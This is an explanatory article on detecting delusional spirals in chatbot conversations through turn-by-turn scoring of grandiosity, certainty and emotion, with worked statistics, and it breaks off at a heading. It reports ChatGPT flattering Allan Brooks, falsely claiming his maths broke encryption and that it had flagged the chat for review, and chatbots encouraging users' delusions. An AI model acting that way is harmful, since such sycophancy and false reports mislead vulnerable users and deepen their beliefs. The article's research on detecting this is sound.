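# Detecting Rising Grandiosity and Emotional Intensity over the Turns of a Dialogue

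## What rises in these conversations, and how a rise is described

A chatbot such as ChatGPT produces each reply from the conversation so far, and the tone of both sides can drift over a long exchange. Sometimes the drift continues in one direction for days or weeks, with the ideas becoming more important, the claims firmer, the imagery more mystical, and the feeling stronger. A long exchange in which user and chatbot reinforce each other's implausible beliefs is called a delusional spiral. Researchers have proposed catching these spirals with a monitor, a program that scores each turn (one message by either speaker) and flags the conversation when the scores look worrying. Anyone who builds a monitor has to decide what to score and what counts as a rise.

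### The case of Allan Brooks

One of the best-documented spirals is that of Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter near Toronto with no history of mental illness. In May 2025, his eight-year-old son showed him a video about the digits of pi, and Brooks asked ChatGPT to explain the number. DT Next's *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here’s how it happens*, a syndicated copy of a New York Times investigation, traces what followed through a transcript of more than 3,000 pages. When the conversation expanded to physics, Brooks remarked that current models of the world looked like a two-dimensional approach to a four-dimensional universe, and ChatGPT called the remark "incredibly insightful". Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who reviewed the transcript, identified this as the point where the replies changed from fairly straightforward and accurate to flattering.

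By midnight, eight hours after the question about pi, ChatGPT had called Brooks's vague idea about time and number "revolutionary". Brooks, who had not finished high school, asked whether he sounded delusional, and ChatGPT replied that he was "not even remotely crazy". On the fifth day he named the chatbot Lawrence. ChatGPT then reported, falsely, that a simulation built on his mathematics had cracked the encryption that protects global payments. The story now involved danger as well as a fortune. Brooks wrote to the US National Security Agency and telephoned the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, and ChatGPT later told him that an intelligence agency was probably watching him. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, read the same transcript. His *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (2025) lists delusions that ChatGPT built up, including that the world's fate lay in Brooks's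 hands and that signals from his future self showed he could not die.

The newspaper counted 300 hours of conversation over 21 days; Adler describes nearly a month. Brooks asked for a reality check more than fifty times and was reassured each time. He stopped believing the story after he described all of it to another chatbot, Google's Gemini, which put the chance that it was true at close to zero. But when the reporters gave Gemini and Anthropic's Claude excerpts from the middle of the conversation and asked for the next reply, both carried on much as ChatGPT had, so Gemini was not simply the more sceptical product. Brooks had given Gemini the story in a single message with no earlier conversation, while with ChatGPT it had built up in small steps.

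Brooks told NPR, "I fully believed it", and described having suicidal thoughts afterwards (*AI chatbots upended their lives. Now they're finding support from each other*, 2026). He sued OpenAI in November 2025. When he tried to report the episode, ChatGPT told him it had flagged the conversation for human review, which it could not do. He also emailed the company's support staff, whose replies were mostly generic or misdirected, according to Nolan's *An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (2025).

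### Four things that can rise

"Escalation" in the Brooks transcript and others like it includes rises in at least four qualities, any of which a monitor could track. Grandiosity is language that attributes exceptional importance, powers or destiny to the user, the chatbot or their ideas. Certainty is how firmly a speaker words a claim, from hedged to beyond doubt. Mystical language refers to hidden, sacred or supernatural meaning. Emotional intensity is how strongly a message expresses emotion, pleasant or unpleasant. The examples below are invented.

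| What the monitor tracks | Low setting | High setting |
|---|---|---|
| Grandiosity | "I found a quicker way to sort my invoices." | "I was born to find this method, and it will remake mathematics." |
| Certainty | "The 8:15 might be late today, I think." | "The 8:15 will be late. There is no possible doubt." |
| Mystical language | "The old radio picks up static at night." | "The static is a voice from beyond the veil." |
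| Emotional intensity | "It was a decent week." | "I'm shaking, I can't stop crying, I've never felt like this!" |

The line about the train expresses certainty but nothing grandiose. Patients can also express grandiose ideas with less certainty. *Understanding, treating, and renaming grandiose delusions* (Isham, Griffith and colleagues, 2019) reports interviews with fifteen people who held or had held such beliefs. One of them, given the name Kit, believed he was Jesus and sometimes wondered, with less conviction, whether he could also walk on water. Asked to tell the story of being Jesus, Kit began with "it's ten years of being sad". A monitor that used excitement as a proxy for grandiosity would have missed that sentence, and one that looked only for firm wording would have missed the speculation about walking on water. Combining the four qualities into one escalation score hides these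 differences, so it makes sense to score them separately at least until someone has shown that they rise and fall together.

### Why a sentiment score can miss elation

The sentiment score, the most common tool for measuring emotion in text, does not measure emotional intensity. Psychologists describe an emotion by its position on separate axes. Valence is how pleasant or unpleasant the emotion is. Arousal is how activated the person is, from calm at one end to excited or afraid at the other. *VAD-Net* (2025), a paper on recognising facial expressions, gives its annotators a similar definition of arousal. A third axis, dominance, is how much the person feels in control. *Dimensional Distribution Emotion State* (2026) puts contentment at 0.75 for valence but only 0.22 for arousal, and sadness at about −0.90 for valence and −0.42 for arousal.

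A score that runs from negative to positive measures only valence, so it can miss a rise in arousal. Suppose a user moves from contentment to elation over thirty turns, with valence going from 0.75 to 0.85 and arousal from 0.2 to 0.9 (the figures for elation are made up). The sentiment curve stays almost flat through the change the monitor was meant to catch. Averaging the scores can also hide mixed feelings. Brooks's story involved riches one day and government surveillance the next, and if a thrilled message scores +0.8 and a frightened one −0.8, their average is zero, the same as the score of a neutral message.

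One partial fix is to ignore the sign of valence and measure only its distance from neutral. *Language-based Valence and Arousal Expressions between the United States and China* (2024) scored posts on Twitter and Weibo with the NRC-VAD lexicon, which gives valence and arousal values for more than 20,000 English words. In that lexicon, very pleasant and very unpleasant words usually have high arousal, so a plot of arousal against valence forms a V. Contentment is an exception because it is far from neutral in valence but quite low in arousal. A monitor that used distance from neutral would therefore misclassify a contented user as excited.

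Scoring arousal directly is no harder. The Twitter and Weibo study takes each word's share of the post, multiplies it by the word's score, and adds up the results:

arousal of message = Σ (times word *w* appears ÷ words in message) × arousal of *w*

A word list that records only valence cannot distinguish elation from contentment, so the choice of list matters. *Sentiment Analysis* (2020), a survey of the field, describes two well-known lists of this kind, AFINN with about 2,500 terms and the Hu and Liu lexicon with about 6,800. NRC-VAD and the older, much smaller ANEW record valence, arousal and dominance.

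For one widely used list of this kind, raters reported how they felt while reading each word, on a valence scale from 1 (happy) to 9 (unhappy), according to the instructions reprinted in *A Multidimensional Framework for Evaluating Lexical Semantic Change with Social Science Applications* (2024). The list therefore records readers' reactions to isolated words, so a monitor that applies it to a chat is making an inference about the writer.

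### What clinicians mean, and what a transcript cannot settle

So far, "grandiosity" has referred to a property of language, whereas a grandiose delusion is something a clinician finds in a person. Isham and colleagues define it as an unfounded belief that one has special powers, wealth, mission or identity. One of their participants believed he was the reincarnation of Albert Einstein, with mathematical abilities to match. The belief can also extend to objects. *Understanding delusions* calls this form a "delusion of invention", and Brooks's levitation machine and force-field vest are close to it. The diagnosis does not require boasting. For the patients Isham and colleagues interviewed, the belief mainly supplied purpose, belonging or an explanation for bad events, and the researchers suggest "delusions of exceptionality" as a better name.

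The American diagnostic manual, DSM-5, quoted in *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)*, defines delusions as fixed beliefs that do not change when the evidence goes against them. Beliefs can be more or less fixed. In the National Academy of Medicine's *What is AI Psychosis?*, the Columbia psychiatrist Ragy Girgis describes a scale from 0 to 6 on which 1 or 2 is typical, 3 to 5 is an attenuated delusion, and only a 6, complete conviction, is a full delusion. Isham and colleagues accepted participants at 50% conviction if they had held the belief for a month. Brooks would be hard to classify under either rule, because he kept asking whether it was all real while acting as though it was.

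Mania, by contrast, is an episode, which the Johns Hopkins Guides define as a distinct period of abnormally elevated, expansive or irritable mood together with increased energy, lasting at least a week (or any length of time if the person needs hospital care) and noticeably different from the person's usual behaviour. Clinicians check for distractibility, irresponsibility or irritability, grandiosity, flight of ideas, increased activity, reduced sleep and excessive talkativeness, which StatPearls (2025), a medical reference work, lists under the mnemonic "DIG FAST". A chat log might show three or four of these. Time stamps can hint at lost sleep, but they could look the same for someone who works nights. Before diagnosing mania, a doctor also orders blood and thyroid tests and a urine drug screen, because stimulants, steroids and an overactive thyroid can all cause similar symptoms.

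"AI psychosis" is the popular name for what happened to Brooks and others, not a diagnosis. Girgis uses it mainly for cases in which a chatbot strengthens an unusual idea that the person already had. *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis* (Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues, 2026) proposes an explicitly provisional mechanism, in which a user's vulnerabilities and habits of use interact with the chatbot's flattery and fabrications. Karthik Sarma, a psychiatrist at the University of California, San Francisco, objects to the name's suggestion that AI causes the psychosis. In UCSF Magazine's *Can AI Cause Psychosis?* he compares heavy chatbot use to one patient's frequent showers during manic episodes. The showers are an early sign of the mania and do not cause it. The research is still at an early stage, and Sarma's group is collecting patients' chat logs to find out whether they contain markers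 of mania or psychosis at all.

The theme of a belief does not identify an illness either. *Delusional Themes Across Affective and Non-Affective Psychoses* reports grandiose delusions in 20% of patients with mania, but also in 7% of those with schizophrenia and 6% of those with delusional disorder. Isham and colleagues cite far higher figures, about half of patients with schizophrenia and two thirds of those with bipolar disorder, presumably because the two sources count different things. Both sources find grandiose delusions in more than one disorder. Outside the clinic, novelists, preachers and people joking with friends often write grandiose and mystical sentences.

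Two professionals assessed even Brooks differently. Nina Vasan, a Stanford psychiatrist who read hundreds of pages of the chats for the newspaper, saw "signs of a manic episode with psychotic features". Brooks's own therapist told the reporters that he did not think Brooks was psychotic or clinically delusional. The two views may not directly contradict each other, since the therapist first saw Brooks in July, weeks after the belief had collapsed. But Vasan also relied on more than the wording of the chats, citing the missed meals, the short nights and the cannabis. A monitor that reads only text has less evidence than either of them, so it can report at most that the language has become more grandiose or more intense.

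### Level and trend

Once a monitor has scored each turn, it can report how high the score stands, at one turn or on average, or how fast it is moving. The former is the level and the latter the trend. A common way to compute a trend is the slope of the straight line that best fits the scores, in points per turn:

slope = Σ (*t* − mean *t*)(*s* − mean *s*) ÷ Σ (*t* − mean *t*)²

where *t* is the number of the turn and *s* its score. Suppose that grandiosity runs from 0 to 10. A user drafting a fantasy epic scores 7, 7, 7, 7, 7 over five turns: average 7, slope 0. Another user scores 1, 2, 3, 4, 5: average 3, slope 1. An alarm set at an average of 6 goes off for the novelist and ignores the climber, and an alarm on the slope does the opposite. A third user scores 1, 1, 1, 1, 6. The average is only 2, yet the slope is again exactly 1, so the slope cannot separate a steady climb from one odd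 message at the end. Anyone who reports a trend should show the curve, or at least say how many turns it rests on.

The clinical definition of mania gives some reason to care about trends, because it requires a change from the person's usual behaviour. But that usual behaviour may not appear in the conversation. Brooks had spent a couple of years asking chatbots about recipes and a dog that ate shepherd's pie, and a monitor that began with the question about pi would have had no record of those earlier chats.

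A monitor also needs a separate curve for each speaker. Brooks wrote about 90,000 words and ChatGPT more than a million, so he wrote at most about one word in twelve. A word count over their combined text would have reflected the chatbot's language almost entirely.

### Measuring a monitor's mistakes

Researchers evaluate a monitor by comparing its flags with the judgement of people who have read the same conversations. Here is an invented result for 1,000 conversations.

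| | Readers: spiral | Readers: harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor flags | 16 | 49 | 65 |
| Monitor does not flag | 4 | 931 | 935 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of all conversations that are true spirals, here 20 of 1,000, or 2%. That is high compared with OpenAI's estimate, reported by NPR, that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users show possible signs of mania or psychosis. Recall is the share of true spirals that the monitor flags, 16 of 20, or 80%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless conversations that it flags, 49 of 980, or 5%. Precision is the share of flagged conversations that are true spirals, 16 of 65, or about 25%. People often confuse the false-positive rate with precision, but a monitor that flags only 5% of harmless conversations can still be wrong in about three-quarters of its flags.

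Raw agreement misleads in a similar way. Monitor and readers agree on 947 of the 1,000 conversations, which sounds excellent until one notices that a program that never flagged anything would agree on 980. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It compares the observed agreement, *p*ₒ, with the agreement that chance alone would produce, *p*ₑ, given how often each side says "spiral":

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) ÷ (1 − *p*ₑ)

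Chance agreement is 0.065 × 0.020 + 0.935 × 0.980, or about 0.918, so kappa is (0.947 − 0.918) ÷ (1 − 0.918), roughly 0.36. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance, which is what the program that never flags gets. Researchers use the same statistic to check whether two human readers agree, and if the readers don't, the columns of the table mean little.

### Where the views part

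There are three views about how to use such scores. The first is to score the user's language. Amanda Askell, who works on Claude's behaviour at Anthropic, told reporters in the account carried by DT Next that the company is working on having Claude express concern when it detects mood shifts or grandiose thoughts. The second is to score the chatbot's replies. Adler told Nolan that OpenAI had classifiers able to detect the over-validation of Brooks but had not connected them to its safety process. When Adler ran such classifiers himself, they marked more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages to Brooks as unwavering agreement, Futurism reported. The third is that companies should not monitor people's language for signs of illness at all. Stanford HAI's *AI’s ‘Delusional Spirals’ (and What to Do About Them)* (2026) reports that even the Stanford researchers who studied nineteen chat logs and suggested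 detection filters acknowledge that privacy concerns could stand in the way. The choice between these views depends on four questions: whether the language really escalates over a conversation, whether the scores measure what their makers claim, how many of the alarms would be false, and whether an alarm can trigger a response that helps the user.

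## The case for scoring the user's language

A company that runs a chatbot can read what a user types, but it cannot see that the user has stopped eating or sleeping. Supporters of scoring users' language therefore regard those words as the nearest observable sign of the user's state. Shimgekar, Gunda and colleagues (2026), in *AI Psychosis*, build on earlier studies that found markers of depression, anxiety and psychosis in written language. They want chatbots to make an easily computed estimate of risk from each message and adapt during the conversation. They point out that most safety tests examine one prompt and one reply, and so miss harm that builds up over replies that would each seem harmless.

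*Breakdowns in Conversational AI* (2026) attributes the same failure to training. Developers mostly train on isolated prompt-reply pairs, but a user's stance shifts gradually, for instance from ambivalence to provocation. In the paper's simulations, chatbots that missed such shifts either repeated themselves or started moralising too soon. The suggested remedies include training on whole sequences and adding a component that detects when a user's justifications intensify.

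*Mind Companion* (2026) describes a therapy chatbot that already works along these lines. A small language model, GPT-4.1-mini, reads the user's words and rates six emotions (anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise) from 0 to 1. The system smooths these ratings into a record of the session, and at the end of the session it updates a long-term record of the user:

new long-term value = 0.4 × session value + 0.6 × old long-term value

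It also marks active delusions, hallucinations and mania as conditions in which talking to a language model may be counterproductive, but the user can continue anyway while the system keeps monitoring. None of the six emotions resembles grandiosity or arousal, so elation would register only as happiness. The long-term record also adapts quickly. If a user's happiness is normally 0.3 and then measures 0.8 in three sessions, the formula raises the user's "normal" to 0.69. The baseline would therefore partly absorb a rise that takes weeks.

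### Word lists and sentiment curves

The simplest scores are word counts. Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC), a program that psychologists have used for decades, sorts words into categories and calculates each category's share of the text. Shimgekar and colleagues use 74 of its measures, which cover emotion, thinking and social life.

Certainty is easy to count in the same way. Hedges, such as "it seems" or "might", soften a claim, and boosters, such as "definitely" or "without question", strengthen it. A certainty score could be the number of boosters minus the number of hedges, divided by the number of words. "I think this might be a pattern" has two hedges in seven words and scores −0.29, while "This is definitely the pattern without question" has two boosters in seven words and scores +0.29. A sentiment score would not detect this change because neither sentence contains an emotional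 word.

For emotion, the NRC-VAD lexicon again supplies the scores, which range from 0 to 1. *Tweet Emotion Dynamics* (2022) gives the examples of "nice", with a valence of 0.93 and an arousal of 0.44, and "despair", with a valence of 0.11 and an arousal of 0.79. Researchers turn these scores into a curve by averaging them over a moving window of recent words, usually 20 to 50, and treat each average as the speaker's emotional state at that point. *Emotion Dynamics in Movie Dialogues* (2021) used this method to measure how quickly and how far a film character departs from their typical state. Later studies also report the recovery rate, or how quickly the speaker returns to that state. A monitor for escalation would presumably check for fast rises with slow or no recovery.

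*The Emotion Dynamics of Literary Novels* (2024) defends word lists because they are simple and easy to interpret, and need no training for each new kind of text. A reviewer who doubts an alarm can look up the words that caused it. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Feel the Difference?*, shortened the window to ten words because therapy sessions are much shorter than novels. Even that is too long for a chatbot user who writes six words at a time, because each window would cover more than one message and the curve would no longer have one value per turn.

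Wang and colleagues also found a reason to be careful with simulated conversations, which much of the research on spirals relies on. They collected 76 real sessions of cognitive behavioural therapy from public video sites and compared the sessions about the three most common problems with sessions written by language models. Arousal varied far more in the real sessions, and real clients used more words that took them away from their usual level of arousal. The emotional curves of real and simulated clients hardly matched, but neither did the curves of different real clients. Because arousal varies more in real clients, a threshold that works on simulated users may be too sensitive for real ones.

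### Forecasting when a discussion will turn hostile

Since 2018, researchers centred on Cornell University have worked on a related problem, predicting when a discussion between people will end in a personal attack. *Conversations Gone Awry* (Zhang, Chang and colleagues, 2018) used 1,270 discussions among Wikipedia editors that all began politely. Half ended in an attack. The researchers paired each of these with a peaceful discussion from the same page, so that a program could not succeed just by recognising quarrelsome topics.

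They then looked only at the first comment and the first reply. Discussions that opened with a direct question, or with a sentence beginning with "you", went wrong more often. Those that opened with thanks, a greeting or a hedge were more likely to stay civil. A classifier using fifty such wording features picked the discussion that would go wrong in 61.6% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing and 72% for human volunteers. Features from a sentiment lexicon reached only 55.4%. When the attack came after the fourth comment, the sentiment features did no better than guessing, while the wording features reached 67.4%. Phrasing predicted trouble better than sentiment did, which is a reason to count hedges and boosters as well as emotions.

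That classifier made a single prediction from the opening. Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil (2019), in *Trouble on the Horizon*, built a model called CRAFT that updates its prediction after every comment. One neural network converts each comment into a list of numbers. A second network processes those lists in order and updates a summary of the discussion, which the model uses to estimate the probability of an attack. The researchers trained CRAFT first on a million unlabelled Wikipedia discussions and then on a few thousand labelled ones. On the Wikipedia test set it had a recall of 77.1%, a precision of 63.7% and a false-positive rate of 44.1%, and its first warning came an average of three comments before the attack. When the researchers shuffled the comments leading up to a warning, the warning disappeared in about a fifth of cases, so CRAFT's predictions depended partly on the order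 of the comments.

Half of the test discussions ended in attacks, and Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil warn that a real system would need a stricter threshold because attacks are rare. *Proactive Moderation of Online Discussions* (2022) describes a working prototype that ran CRAFT on live Wikipedia discussions and kept each discussion's past forecasts, so that it could show moderators the trend as well as the latest forecast.

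Progress since then has been modest. *Conversations Gone Awry, But Then?* (Tran, Gangavarapu and colleagues, 2025) tested thirteen models on 19,578 Reddit discussions. The best, Google's Gemma2 9B, was right 71.0% of the time, compared with 62.8% for CRAFT. *Forecasting Communication Derailments Through Conversation Generation* (Zhang, McKeown and Muresan, 2025) reports that language models recognise offensive speech well but struggle to forecast it. Zhang and colleagues improved the forecasts by having a model write several possible continuations and taking the consensus.

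In *Wait! There's a Way Out*, Kim, Nguyen and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil (2026) used simulated continuations differently, to decide when to hold back an alarm. They found that 61% of Gemma2's alarms came just before the tension dropped, compared with 24% for nine volunteers who read discussions one comment at a time. On average, the volunteers raised the alarm at a lower level of estimated tension than the model did, so they were not simply more reluctant. They seemed to sense which tense moments would pass. Kim and colleagues therefore added a waiting rule. When the risk crosses the threshold, the system generates ten possible next replies, and if at least eight of them would bring the risk back down, it waits for the real reply.

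| Model on Reddit discussions | Accuracy | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRAFT (Tran and colleagues) | 62.8% | 81.1% | 55.5% |
| Gemma2 9B (Kim and colleagues) | 70.9% | 76.1% | 34.3% |
| Gemma2 9B with the waiting rule (Kim and colleagues) | 70.9% | 68.4% | 26.7% |

The waiting rule removed more than a fifth of the false alarms but made the model miss more attacks. It still did better than raising the threshold. At the same false-positive rate, the model without the rule had lower recall, even when the researchers used the test answers to choose its threshold.

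The methods carry over to chatbot conversations more easily than the cues do. Two people increasingly disagree before a personal attack, whereas the two sides increasingly agree in a delusional spiral. A blunt question is a bad sign on Wikipedia, but Allan Brooks's blunt questions to ChatGPT about whether any of it was real were the most hopeful messages in the transcript. A model trained on quarrels might well have rated the worst parts of that conversation as calm.

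### From scores to an alarm

Kim and colleagues' point that the score and the decision are separate matters applies to every method here. Suppose a monitor gives six successive user messages the scores 0.40, 0.45, 0.55, 0.60, 0.70 and 0.80. The least-squares slope is 0.08 per turn. An alarm could go off when the slope passes some limit, or the monitor could use a cumulative sum, a technique that the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954 and that factories use to notice when a process drifts:

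S = max(0, previous S + score − 0.5)

The sum S adds up the amount by which each score exceeds 0.5. It never drops below zero, so a run of quiet messages can't hide a later rise. In this example, the alarm goes off when S exceeds 0.5. The table compares the conversation whose scores climb with one whose scores stay at 0.58.

| User message | Climbing score | Slope so far | S | Flat score | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
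| 1 | 0.40 | – | 0.00 | 0.58 | 0.08 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.050 | 0.00 | 0.58 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 0.55 | 0.075 | 0.05 | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.070 | 0.15 | 0.58 | 0.32 |
| 5 | 0.70 | 0.075 | 0.35 | 0.58 | 0.40 |
| 6 | 0.80 | 0.080 | **0.65, alarm** | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| 7 | | | | 0.58 | **0.56, alarm** |

A slope alarm set at 0.06 would go off at the third message, three turns before the cumulative sum alarm. But one odd message can still produce the slope over so few points, whereas the cumulative sum needs more evidence to trigger an alarm. The cumulative sum also triggers an alarm for the user on the right of the table, whose language has not changed, because its fixed reference of 0.5 makes it detect a sustained high level rather than a trend.

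Measuring each user against their own past fixes this. Lai and Mihailidis (2025), in *PersonaDrift*, did so for people with dementia, whose replies to a reminder system can become emotionally flat as the illness progresses. Their reference is the user's average over the first ten replies. They were looking for a fall, and turned round to look for a rise, the rule is:

S = max(0, previous S + score − baseline − *k*)

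where *k* is a small allowance for ordinary variation. With a baseline of 0.58 and *k* at 0.05, the flat user's sum stays at zero for ever.

Lai and Mihailidis tested the rule on eight simulated users over sixty days. They gradually removed the emotion from some of the replies, and the program tracked the tone with several measures, including VADER, a widely used sentiment tool. For most users, the cumulative sum reached an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) above 0.98. A method that gives more weight to recent replies did much worse on one user who was warm in the mornings and irritable in the evenings, with an F1 of 0.32 when the change was slow. The results are encouraging, but the test was very easy because the replies were short answers to routine reminders and the researchers had inserted the change themselves. The baseline also has to come from a normal period, and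 a chat that begins in the middle of a spiral doesn't include one.

Cumulative sums are good at detecting changes as data arrive but sensitive to tuning, according to *Variance component score test for multivariate change point detection* (2026), which deals with monitoring psychiatric patients through their phones. In the example above, raising the reference from 0.5 to 0.6 stops the alarm in the flat conversation, but the climbing one then also reaches its sixth message without an alarm. The same paper distinguishes live detection from detection in a finished record, where the program can compare the data on both sides of a suspected change. Someone looking for the turning point in a complete transcript can likewise use the later messages, which a live monitor would not yet have.

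Whoever sets the limit also needs to know how scores move in ordinary conversations. *Towards Understanding and Measuring COGNITIVE ATROPHY in LLM Behaviour* (2026) combines five ratings of each user message into a risk index from 0 to 1 and fits a slope to each conversation. Across 72 counselling dialogues from two collections, risk rose in 15, stayed flat in 16 and fell in 41. The average slope was negative in both collections, but the steepest rise was 0.046 per turn, so a slope limit has to allow for some fairly sharp rises in counselling conversations.

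### How DelusionScore was built

Word lists contain only the words someone thought to include, while a trained classifier learns from labelled examples which features of a text matter. The most relevant classifier for delusional spirals is DelusionScore, which Shimgekar and colleagues trained on 1,500 delusion-related and 1,500 other Reddit posts.

Each post's label came from the forum it appeared in. The delusion-related posts came from forums where people describe psychosis-like experiences, such as r/Paranoia, r/HearingVoicesNetwork and r/Depersonalization, and the others came from forums such as r/Cooking, r/DIY and r/AskPhysics. Two annotators labeled 100 posts without relying on the forum's name, and their labels matched the forum-based ones in 80% of cases. So the training labels contain a fair number of errors.

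A small language model converts each post into an embedding, here a list of 384 numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings have similar lists. Logistic regression then learns one weight for each number and turns the weighted sum into a probability:

DelusionScore = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(*w*₁*x*₁ + … + *w*₃₈₄*x*₃₈₄ + *b*))

where the *x* values are the embedding, the *w* values are the weights, and *b* is a constant. The result lies between 0 and 1. One post, whose writer felt that the world was staged for them to observe, scored 0.94, and advice about heat transfer scored 0.07. On a quarter of the posts, which the researchers had kept out of training, precision was 0.94 and recall 0.88. If half of those posts were delusion-related, as in the full collection, the classifier flagged about 6% of the ordinary ones. Those figures measure how well it tells the two sets of forums apart, which leaves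 open whether it has learned to recognise delusion or only topic.

The researchers had no chatbot logs from the people who wrote the posts, and testing on vulnerable people would have been risky, so they created simulated users, which are language models that play the human side of a conversation. They started with 1,166 Reddit users who had each posted at least 100 times in the delusion-related forums, and 27,734 users from the other forums who had never posted in the mental health forums.

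The two groups differed in many ways besides delusion, so the researchers matched them. They used each user's number of posts, LIWC measures and embeddings to estimate the probability that the user belonged to the delusion group (the propensity score). They sorted users into seven bands with similar probabilities, dropped one band that had too few comparison users, and compared the groups within each remaining band. This left all 1,166 users in the delusion group and 18,596 comparison users. The average gap between the groups on the matched characteristics fell from 0.30 to 0.10 standard deviations.

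To simulate each user, GPT-5-nano received five of the real person's old posts and an instruction to reply in that person's style in one to three sentences. On the LIWC measures, its messages correlated more strongly with the real person's posts (0.75 to 0.80) than with those of a random user from the same band (0.61 to 0.70). This is decent evidence that the imitation captured style, but it is no evidence of how the person would respond to half an hour of agreement from a chatbot.

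### What the scores did in the simulated conversations

Each simulated user talked to GPT-5, LLaMA-8B or Qwen-8B for 34 turns. The delusion group's scores rose with all three chatbots, while the comparison group's scores fell slightly.

| Chatbot | Delusion group, mean | Slope per turn | Comparison group, mean | Slope per turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.75 | +0.021 | 0.37 | −0.013 |
| LLaMA-8B | 0.72 | +0.018 | 0.38 | −0.014 |
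| Qwen-8B | 0.74 | +0.020 | 0.37 | −0.012 |

The groups differed by more than two standard deviations for every chatbot. The rise also appeared in conversations of 20 and 50 turns with Qwen-8B, and at different settings for the randomness of its replies. When the researchers told the chatbot the user's current score at each turn, the scores fell instead.

*AI Psychosis* reports inconsistent slopes for the comparison group, and they need checking before anyone uses them to set an alarm. The text gives an average slope of −0.018 in one place and a slope of −0.016 in another, but all three slopes in the table lie between −0.012 and −0.014, and an average cannot fall outside the range of its values. The slope is negative in every version, so the mistake does not change the finding, but the table is the safer source.

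The other problem is that the figures imply a DelusionScore above the maximum of 1. A steady rise of 0.021 per turn over 34 turns adds up to about 0.69, so with a mean of 0.75, the score would go from 0.40 to 1.10. The most likely explanation is that "turn" means a user message in the slopes but a message by either speaker in the count of 34. Each conversation would then have 17 scores, and the score would go from 0.58 to 0.92.

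An example conversation in the appendix supports this reading. It has 17 user messages and 17 replies, with scores only for the user, and the slope of those scores is 0.0225 per user message. A comparison conversation beside it has a slope of −0.012. Both slopes are close to those in the table. However, the line for the 50-turn conversations with Qwen-8B would end at about 1.04, so those scores must have levelled off towards the end.

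Shimgekar and colleagues also sorted the language into eleven themes, including grandiosity, with keywords such as "special", "destined" and "superior". In the delusion group, the slopes for grandiosity were 0.0090 with GPT-5, 0.0094 with LLaMA-8B and 0.0127 with Qwen-8B. In the comparison group, they were slightly negative. Grandiosity was in the middle of the range across themes or a little below it. Doubts about whether reality is real rose most steeply, with slopes of 0.0130 to 0.0187.

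Every theme's score rose more slowly than the overall score for the same chatbot. This could be because conversations drifted from low-scoring themes to high-scoring ones, or because the theme slopes count both speakers' messages as turns. Counting both would halve the slopes, and on average the theme slopes are about half the overall ones. But the comparison group's theme slopes are only about a tenth of its overall slopes, which halving cannot explain. It seems wise to compare the grandiosity slopes with those of other themes rather than with the table above.

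A more serious doubt concerns the matching. When the researchers repeated the analysis without it, the delusion group's slope with GPT-5 went from +0.021 to −0.001. With Qwen-8B it fell to +0.004, and only LLaMA-8B kept most of its rise, at +0.014. Matching should mainly affect the comparison group, since all 1,166 users in the delusion group stayed in, so the change must come from which users the researchers simulated, how they weighted the bands, or variation between runs. The delusion group's average stayed high in both analyses (0.81 with GPT-5 without matching), so the difference in level is much better established than the rise.

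The simulation may also have contributed to the rise. One language model imitated a troubled person and another replied, and Shimgekar and colleagues acknowledge that two models can reinforce each other in ways that a person and a model might not. They describe the conversations as stress tests.

The example conversation shows how such a monitor would perform turn by turn. The user imagines running a café and gradually comes to feel that it exists. The first message scores 0.42, while the comparison conversation opens with a remark about somebody's fat paycheck that scores 0.45, so no threshold on the opening message could have singled out the café user. After that, the comparison scores never rise above 0.48, while the café scores climb to 0.90. The climb is so uneven that a rule requiring six increases in a row would never trigger, and near the end the score drops from 0.88 to 0.48 in a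 single step.

With the same settings as before, the cumulative sum raises no alarm in the paycheck conversation but raises one at the seventh user message in the café conversation. By then the chatbot had already called the café "almost like a calling" and told the user it sounded like a memory and not a fantasy.

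## The case for watching the chatbot's replies

A monitor that scored the chatbot's replies in the simulated café conversation could have flagged the words "almost like a calling" as soon as the model wrote them.

*Measuring Risk, Not Harm*, by Akpinar, Kim and colleagues at Microsoft (2026), makes the fullest case for watching the chatbot's replies. It starts from the fact that a developer controls what its chatbot writes but not what users write. OpenAI used this control in April 2025, when it changed the replies for everyone using GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, by withdrawing an update. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* quotes the company's explanation that the update had aimed to please users, including by "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions".

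Judging a reply also requires no diagnosis of the user. Whether an affectionate message harms its reader depends on the reader's circumstances, which the monitor cannot detect, and any harm may take weeks to develop. Akpinar and colleagues therefore look for risk factors, which are narrowly defined chatbot behaviours that could plausibly lead to harm. Anyone reading the text can tell that a chatbot begged its user to stay without knowing how dependent the user has become. The researchers also warn against using the flags to judge individual users. If the flags are used only to judge replies, a false alarm mislabels a chatbot's sentence, which is less serious than mislabelling someone's mental state.

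The replies may even cause the rise. The researchers in Stanford HAI's account describe users who offer a grandiose or paranoid idea and a model that affirms it, encourages it and sometimes helps build on it, without the resistance a friend would offer. 404 Media's *Researchers Simulated a Delusional User to Test Chatbot Safety* describes a test in which researchers at the City University of New York and King's College London played an invented user with symptoms of psychosis in conversations with several chatbots. Grok and Gemini encouraged the delusions, while Claude and a newer ChatGPT model were more restrained. Since the character was the same each time, the difference came mainly from the models. However, a test with an invented user cannot show how much flattery affects a real one, and some people are already delusional when they start talking to a chatbot.

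### OpenAI's classifiers and the Brooks transcript

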